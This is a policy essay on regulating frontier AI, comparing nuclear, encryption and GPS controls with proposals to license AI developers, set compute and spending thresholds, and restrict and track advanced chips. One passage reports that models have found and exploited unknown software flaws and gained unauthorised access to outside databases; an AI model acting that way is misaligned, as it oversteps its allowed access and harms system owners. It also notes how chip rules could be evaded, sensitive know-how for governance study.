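In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a US president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

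The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has been joined by nearly every state, usually gets much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get help with civil nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check each state's accounts of its nuclear material against what they can measure, and install seals and cameras. Exporting countries also agree among themselves what they will sell and to whom.

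The method works because the hard part of making a nuclear bomb is physical. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant and specialised equipment. Few companies can build that equipment, and a state that buys it tends to attract attention.

The treaty did not stop every state from pursuing nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. States then agreed on stronger inspections that can cover sites a government has not declared, but each state chooses whether to accept them. North Korea joined, had a dispute with the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

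Suppliers can also fail to protect their technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took designs for its centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, back to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. He later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This theft by an insider at an approved organisation did great damage, but Khan's customers still had to obtain thousands of precision parts, assemble them and keep the machines running. Libya spent years buying from him and had no working enrichment plant when it abandoned the effort in 2003.

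It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the treaty. Most states never seriously tried to build a bomb. Some that did, such as South Korea and Taiwan, depended on the United States for their defence and stopped under American pressure. Kennedy was also giving a warning, so the gap between what he warned of and what happened does not measure what the treaty prevented. The fairest reading is that inspections and export rules made a bomb slow and expensive to build and difficult to hide, which gave diplomacy time to work.

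### Encryption and hacking tools

Encryption controls were much less successful. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because officials feared that adversaries would use it to hide their communications. Companies could generally export software with keys of up to 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student with access to roughly 120 workstations broke one such key in about eight days.

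Strong encryption was already spreading by then. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. His supporters later published the source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. As *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts, encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change, and the US government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

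The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case left less binding law than people often assume. The panel's reasoning also applies poorly to AI weights, because it relied on programmers reading source code and using it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody reads a model's weights that way.

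Encryption export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, because software companies often shipped weak encryption abroad. But capable foreign governments could write their own strong encryption, so it was mostly ordinary users who went without. Some of the damage outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak 1990s keys, because software still supported them.

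In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty states that coordinate their export controls, tried to restrict "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The control covered the systems that create and deliver such software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. But security researchers share the same kind of knowledge across borders when they report a flaw to the company that must fix it.

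When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, so many researchers and companies objected that officials withdrew it. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the United States put a revised rule into force in 2022. Because the original US draft never took effect, researchers were mostly describing harm they expected. Even so, officials took more than eight years to produce a rule that separated selling spyware from fixing software. A rule about AI models that find software flaws faces the same problem, because attackers and defenders ask the model for much the same thing.

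### Satellite navigation

The US government had far better control over its Global Positioning System (GPS) than over encryption. It owns the satellites, and nobody can copy them. Until 2000 it made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

Other countries responded by building their own satellite navigation systems. China developed BeiDou, Europe paid for Galileo, and Russia brought its GLONASS network back into full use. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats this as a close parallel to frontier AI, because even allies did not trust American assurances enough to depend on them. These countries also wanted the industry and military independence that come with owning such a system, so the threat of losing access was not their only motive. But a government that fully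 controls a service can still lose influence over its users if they have the money and time to build a substitute.

AI models take less time to build than a constellation of satellites, though few countries can afford to build the best ones. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic gave other states a reason to try building their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* also points out that the directive was unusual because it restricted access to a service that was already running. COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War, restricted machines and blueprints.

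### What separates success from failure

Five conditions explain much of this record. A restriction works better when:

- the dangerous thing needs a scarce physical input
- outsiders can detect the activity
- few suppliers exist
- people who accept the restriction get something in return
- copying is expensive

Nuclear controls met most of these conditions and encryption controls met none. The table compares both with the three things a government might restrict in AI. The entries are rough judgements.

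| Condition | Nuclear material | Encryption software | AI chips | Model weights | Model services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes | No | Yes | Only for running them | Yes, the provider's chips |
| Detectable activity | Mostly | No | Large sites only | No | Yes, to the provider |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes, very few | Only until a copy gets out | Yes, at the frontier |
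| Something offered in return | Yes, civil nuclear help | No | Possible, a steady supply | Little so far | Yes, continued access |
| High cost of copying | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly, because of distillation |

Chips most closely resemble nuclear material, and model weights encryption software. A government can still restrict chips with some hope of success after a model's weights have become public, which matters for the order in which it acts.

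Model services do well on most of the conditions in the table, but only while the provider has the sole copy of the weights and nobody offers an equally good open-weight model. GPS also did well on most of these conditions, and the United States still could not stop others from building alternatives.

The laboratory scheme does not fit the pattern neatly. Bacteria are easy to copy, many occur in nature, and a small theft is hard to detect, so the scheme should have done badly. Yet laboratories have reported no thefts in the years described above. One explanation is that very few people want to steal anthrax. If so, an imperfect restriction can be good enough when demand for misuse is low. That is encouraging for a narrow restriction on help with biological weapons but discouraging for one on hacking, because many criminals are looking for better hacking tools and can make money from them.

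### Where the nuclear comparison fails

People who want to control AI often take nuclear weapons as their model, and the comparison is reasonable for chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He bases his proposals for international agreements on this small number of manufacturers. His argument assumes that the best models will keep needing ever more computing power. He accepts that it becomes much weaker if the need for large concentrations of chips falls because algorithms improve or training is spread over many sites.

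The biggest difference between nuclear and AI controls is how long a threshold stays useful. The amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. Inspectors assume that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one, and a treaty can use a figure like that for decades. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given AI ability about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years.

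Stealing an AI model is also much more damaging than stealing nuclear designs. Khan stole designs, and the countries that bought them still needed years of work and a supply of special parts. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can often rent the chips to run it.

Inspectors would also have trouble keeping track of model weights. They can weigh uranium and compare the result with a state's accounts to check whether any is missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so there would be no shortfall to find. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips, but they could not prove that nobody had copied the weights.

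The Non-Proliferation Treaty also depends on separating civil from military use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, whereas weapons designers prefer about 90%. Suppliers can therefore provide reactor fuel without handing over bomb material, and inspectors can measure the difference. There is no similar measurement for telling a model that finds security flaws for defenders from one that finds them for attackers. The nearest equivalent to low-enriched fuel is a model with safeguards that block dangerous requests. A developer can offer such a model only as a service, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

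## Licensing the organisations that train frontier models

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues cited the US laboratory scheme as a precedent in an early proposal to license AI developers. They also cited the special certificate that US aviation rules require before anyone flies an experimental aircraft. In both cases officials give permission before there is a product to sell. The group proposed a licence to release a model widely, much like approval to sell a medicine, and possibly another to develop it.

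The case for licensing development, rather than only reviewing finished products, is that a model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, employees can leak it, and the developer may already be using it internally. Some developers may never release a model and sell only what it produces.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, sets out a more detailed scheme with three licences:

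- A training licence, for developers who plan a training run above 10^25 operations.
- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their chips and run know-your-customer checks.
- An application licence, for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the purpose and the sector, and approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability.

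The training licence would affect a small number of companies, but the other two would affect many more. Roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the data centre limit of 10^17 operations per second, and at that speed it would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations. Such a low limit makes it harder to split a training run among small sites, but it would also cover universities and businesses with no plans to train a frontier model. ControlAI wants the application licence so that a developer can't build a general-purpose model and then seek approval for only one narrow use, but this licence could cover thousands of software companies, and most of the paperwork would fall on companies that create little of the risk.

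### Deciding who needs a licence

A licensing scheme first needs a rule for who must apply. The rule is usually based on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before a run starts and an inspector can compare the estimate with the developer's chips. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than that, so on these figures it does not cover most of the models that one of the leading developers released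 that year.

According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figures include post-training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving that work out. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then make each operation about three times as productive. If he is right, a 10^26 threshold would have caught Fable 5.0 but could miss a later model that is equally capable.

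Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson about regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 27 months of progress, after which officials would have to cut it again.

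David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that a bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks gave the 10^27 figure, weakens the first point, at least for Anthropic, but the second is harder to answer. A threshold tied to a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, so it covers more companies every year. If the threshold instead follows the leading developers, it can stay high, but older abilities are no longer controlled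 while they are still dangerous. Legislators have to choose between these approaches before they can set a number.

The way officials count training compute also matters, because a model distilled from a larger one may need only a modest training run of its own. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the operations used to produce synthetic training data.

Testing what a model can do avoids these problems because it measures what people worry about. Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

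Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test cannot be applied until there is a model to test. By then the developer has weights that someone could steal, and may have guarded them poorly because no rule yet applied. Anderljung and colleagues suggested testing copies of the model partway through training and predicting dangerous abilities from data, algorithms and compute. The executive order lets developers ask about a model still under development. These steps shorten the delay, but a developer still has to start a training run without knowing which rules will apply at the end.

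The tests are also becoming less informative, so a model that passes them may still be dangerous. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, so a lower figure means a better model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thought it much better than compute alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency. Developers can check it while the model is still training. However, as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect post-training,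 so an official who relied on it would miss abilities that models gain there, such as solving science problems and writing code.

Some rules apply to companies rather than individual models. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would cover any developer that spent more than 1 billion dollars on frontier AI research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The bill would limit how covered companies use compute and new models for research, but a licensing scheme could use the same trigger. Once a company qualified, its efficient models would be covered along with its expensive ones, which addresses the problem seen in Kaplan's figures.

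A spending threshold can also miss capable developers. Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A billion-dollar threshold would probably have missed it in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. It would also miss a later company that reached the same abilities for less than a billion dollars.

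Revenue is the easiest figure to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities. California applies most of its duties only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and New York replaced a trigger based on the cost of compute with the same revenue figure, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a revenue threshold would exempt a laboratory with rich investors and no sales. *More on SB 53* also objects that California counts a company's whole revenue, including sales unrelated to AI, and that a sharp cut-off distorts competition between firms on either side of it.

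Suppose a developer earns 200 million dollars, spends 600 million on research and uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out to be excellent at hacking. It would fall outside both of California's existing tests and SB 27's spending test. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover it before training, and a capability test would cover it afterwards. It is therefore sensible to require developers to register once they pass either a compute or a spending threshold, and to base the strictness of the conditions on capability test results. Officials would also need the power to add a model by name.

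### What the applicant must show, and to whom

A developer applying for a training licence has not yet trained the model, so officials have to judge the organisation. Anderljung and colleagues would ask whether it can protect the model from theft, has assessed the risks of the planned run, and keeps a register of safety incidents. ControlAI would also require a plan for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. An inspector can check much of this with ordinary methods, such as reading access records and interviewing staff.

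Approval for release is harder to judge. The developer would have to report which dangerous abilities the model has and how reliably it does what its users and developer intend, and outside experts would examine the results. Anderljung and colleagues would measure danger against what people can already do without the model, so giving instructions that anyone can find in a library would not count against the model. They admitted in 2023 that test methods were immature, and METR's more recent difficulties suggest they still are. An official can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but there is no agreed pass mark for safety.

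Anderljung and colleagues did not say which agency should do this work. ControlAI proposes an independent commission whose members the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from developers could fund it, as fees from drug companies help fund US drug regulation. Fees let an agency hire experts without waiting for Congress, but because so few developers would pay them, the agency might come to depend on the companies it polices.

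That is one route to regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. Capture can also happen when only the developers understand the technology, because officials then have to take their word for it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested rotating officials between roles, involving many interest groups in rulemaking and making former regulators wait before they take jobs in the industry. It is probably more important to pay enough to recruit people who could work at the leading developers, which would be expensive.

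### Conditions, inspection and suspension

The official would then attach conditions to the licence, which could allow release without limits, allow it only with safeguards, or forbid it. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in ability between one model and the next, and repeat their risk assessments when someone discovers a new ability after release. Later additions can make an approved model more capable, so a single licensing decision isn't enough.

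ControlAI's conditions are much stricter and would ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems that improve or develop other AI systems. There is no agreed test for whether a system meets the first description. Read literally, the second ban would stop developers from using AI coding tools to build their next model, which they now do routinely. Officials could not enforce these bans without much narrower definitions.

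To check compliance, inspectors would need powers to demand documents, visit sites and order audits. Developers would have to report serious accidents, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. An agency that collects technical details about every leading model becomes a target for spies, so Anderljung and colleagues advised collecting only what the agency clearly needs and showing it to few people.

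When a developer breaks the rules, the agency could publish its name, fine it or withdraw its licence. ControlAI would also let a security board order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. Stopping the next training run would delay the developer without affecting existing customers. Officials may hesitate to switch off a service, because that would also cut off hospitals and businesses that did nothing wrong. A workable licence would set out these steps in advance and specify what happens to the weights, since a suspended developer still has them.

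Shutdown powers have also lost political support. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### What the law requires now

The executive order of June 2026 does not create a licensing requirement. Its section on frontier models states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and elsewhere the order preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

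California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models and tell the state about serious incidents. No official approves the plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

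The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet objections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The department can therefore recommend correcting the threshold in light of Kaplan's figures, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to do it. Legislators also dropped mandatory independent audits from the draft.

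New York's RAISE Act comes closer to a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). It must renew the statement every two years and help pay for the office that oversees the law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The department can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This is still registration, because a developer that files the required information does not need the department's approval to train or release a model.

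The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so training a model more efficiently doesn't guarantee an exemption. The Act supervises developers without licensing them, since they don't need permission before release. But the Commission can later order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

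China's rules are the closest to a licence in substance. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The registration is officially called a filing, but in practice companies wait for officials to accept it before launching. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that the company's testers have marked as unacceptable. Companies that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. China therefore licenses the public release of models, mostly to control their output, and a company can train a dangerous model for private use without approval under these rules.

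| Rules | What triggers them | Main duty | Can officials refuse in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary access for government testers | No |
| California | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for most duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it | No |
| New York | Frontier model and revenue | File a statement and publish a safety plan | No |
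| European Union | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notify, test and reduce risks | No, but they can order withdrawal later |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Yes, for public release |

### What US agencies could do without a new law

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, examined whether the US government could build a licensing system from powers it already has. They concluded that agencies could assemble parts of one with their existing powers, but that a complete system would need new legislation.

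The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their large training runs, security and safety tests. Critics argued that Congress had meant the Act to increase production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally weak, at least as an objection to collecting information. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the version of the Act that they studied ran only until September 2025. The Act is a poor basis for a permanent register because Congress must keep renewing it.

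Export controls looked more durable. Bullock and colleagues expected the government to use them further, as it did in the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. But they are poorly suited to deciding whether an American company may train a model for American customers. The government can also attach conditions to its contracts, but these affect only companies that want its business. Bullock and colleagues thought officials were unlikely to use the laboratory scheme itself, because its powers concern biological agents and toxins.

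Since then the government has relied mainly on agreements with developers. By mid-2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had arrangements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS. These arrangements give officials much of the information that a licence application would contain, but no legal right to refuse permission.

### Licensing compared with disclosure and liability

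Disclosure and liability mostly work after a developer has made its decision, which is a serious weakness when the harm could be irreversible. Penalties may also be too small to matter. California's maximum for one violation is about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that needs a licence has to satisfy officials before it can proceed. Licensing can also cover theft and internal use, which customers may never notice.

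Liability lets victims sue a developer for the harm its model helped to cause. Officials don't have to know in advance what good practice looks like, because a court can decide later whether the developer took reasonable care. Liability also applies to companies below any licensing threshold. But when a criminal uses a model in an attack, victims have to show that the model made a difference and that the developer should answer for someone else's crime. No developer could pay for the damage of a severe pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the worst harms.

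The best argument against licensing is that officials would have to write standards that nobody yet knows how to write. Developers would then work to satisfy those standards even if better methods appeared. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger and warned that regulation can entrench established companies. The power to refuse licences also lets a government favour its friends or punish its critics, and a duty to publish gives it much less opportunity to do so.

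Supporters of disclosure hope that it will supply the missing knowledge. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. They think this produces evidence for stronger rules later, although California still has to build much of the capacity to check. The approach makes sense if there is time to learn from smaller failures. The power to stop a model is already in dispute in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates complained in October 2026 that a leaked bill written by Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

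Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 met that test. The evidence of danger is now stronger, as *Trust but Verify* notes that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Safety standards have improved less, which favours a narrow training licence based on things officials can already check, above all whether a developer can keep its model weights from being stolen. If a licence required proof that a model was safe, officials would have to certify something that the best evaluators still struggle to measure.

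## Controlling the chips needed to train and run models

A training licence does little good unless officials can find developers who train without one, and tracking the chips gives them the best chance of doing so. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is also hard to hide.

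### How many chips a model needs

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers usually train with. In practice it manages about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14, because it often has to wait for data. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so each chip gets through about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and the developer needs

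10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At around $30,000 each, the chips for the training run would cost close to a billion dollars. With cooling and networking, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes. A developer could use a tenth of the chips, but the run would then take nearly two and a half years, and rivals would have moved ahead by then.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in one server, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, so a single server can just hold the model. Large models often use only some of their weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). If this model uses 50 billion, at about two operations per weight, each token takes about 10^11 operations. Even with the chips at a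 tenth of their training speed, the server would produce about 3,200 tokens a second, enough to run dozens of automated hacking agents at once.

A mass-market service that gave 100 million people 10,000 tokens each a day would need about 3,600 of these servers, or 29,000 chips, nearly as many as the training run. Until better algorithms bring these numbers down, chip controls can therefore limit who trains a frontier model and who offers one to the public. They can't stop a criminal gang or a spy agency from running a copy of the weights it already has, so restricting that use depends on keeping the weights secure.

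### Export licences

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly through export licences. A seller tells the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and officials from several departments decide. The law also covers goods made abroad with American technology, so the United States can control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's branches in other countries, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

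Officials at first refused applications to send the best chips to China by default. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of these chips. To qualify, a chip must meet a limit on memory speed and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a TPP of nearly 16,000, but its newer Blackwell B200 is over the limit at about 36,000.

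The exporter must certify that it will send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The cap is generous: if US customers had bought 200,000 of a chip, China could receive 100,000, enough for three simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations.

A licence application identifies the declared buyer, and the laboratory test shows whether the chips match the exporter's description. Neither can reveal a buyer who later resells the chips, and smugglers don't apply for licences. In November 2026 the bureau therefore began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a risk of chips being passed on. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting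 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Congress may partly reverse the January policy's approach by limiting what officials can approve. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would tighten China's access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Among other measures, congressional leaders had agreed to include a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

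### Approved data centres

Licensing every shipment is slow, so in October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a programme for data centres abroad. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes the programme's members as "preapproved trusted end users". An operator applies once, and officials look at who owns it, who its customers are and how it guards the chips. If they approve, sellers can ship to it without a new licence for each order.

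Of all the chip controls, this programme comes closest to a list of approved operators. Officials can examine a site before the chips arrive, and the operator has a reason to keep to the conditions because it wants more chips. The bureau can also withdraw approval. At the end of 2025 it removed three facilities in China from the wider programme for trusted buyers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). But the programme gives officials no information about operators who never apply, and inspecting a building doesn't show what customers compute there.

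### Customer checks by cloud providers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that letting someone use a computer remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

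A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The threshold is low enough to cover any serious training run and many services that only run models. Overseas data centres that serve such companies must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

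The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of 45 unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could easily run many copies of a finished model. Because the rule depends on what the seller knows, a Chinese company might also get around it by renting through a firm in Singapore that conceals its owner.

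The new licence requirement covers the chips rather than their rental, so it is awkward to apply to chips that a data centre already has. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so the main threat to them is losing their next order of chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which would give the policy a firmer legal basis if it became law.

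### Registers and location checks

A register would record who owns each chip and where it is, so that an inspector could notice missing chips. US rules require only part of the information for such a register. Under the January policy, for example, an exporter must list the remote users in China and several other countries. Even a complete register would become inaccurate if an owner lied about a sale, so some legislators want a way to check a chip's location directly.

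One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a signal. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns an answer that requires a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must travel both ways, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server there over fibre. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

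Location checks would expose a chip that had moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not one that had moved a short distance across a border. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, and officials would then have to find out whether it had been stolen or had lost power. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to answer the checks from another machine. The checks also would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, since a chip rented in Malaysia is where its owner says it is.

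The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account needs some caution because he co-sponsors the bill that would require tracking and said that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia had little reason to exaggerate how easily it could comply with a rule that its trade association opposed.

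That bill, the Chip Security Act, would also make chipmakers report signs that chips had gone to forbidden buyers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and legislators considered adding it to the defence bill, but as of early December it was not law. It may also turn out milder than its supporters hope. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let exporters choose signal checks, on-site audits or, in some cases, regular certificates from an American company that controls the chips. The certificates would depend on that company being reliable.

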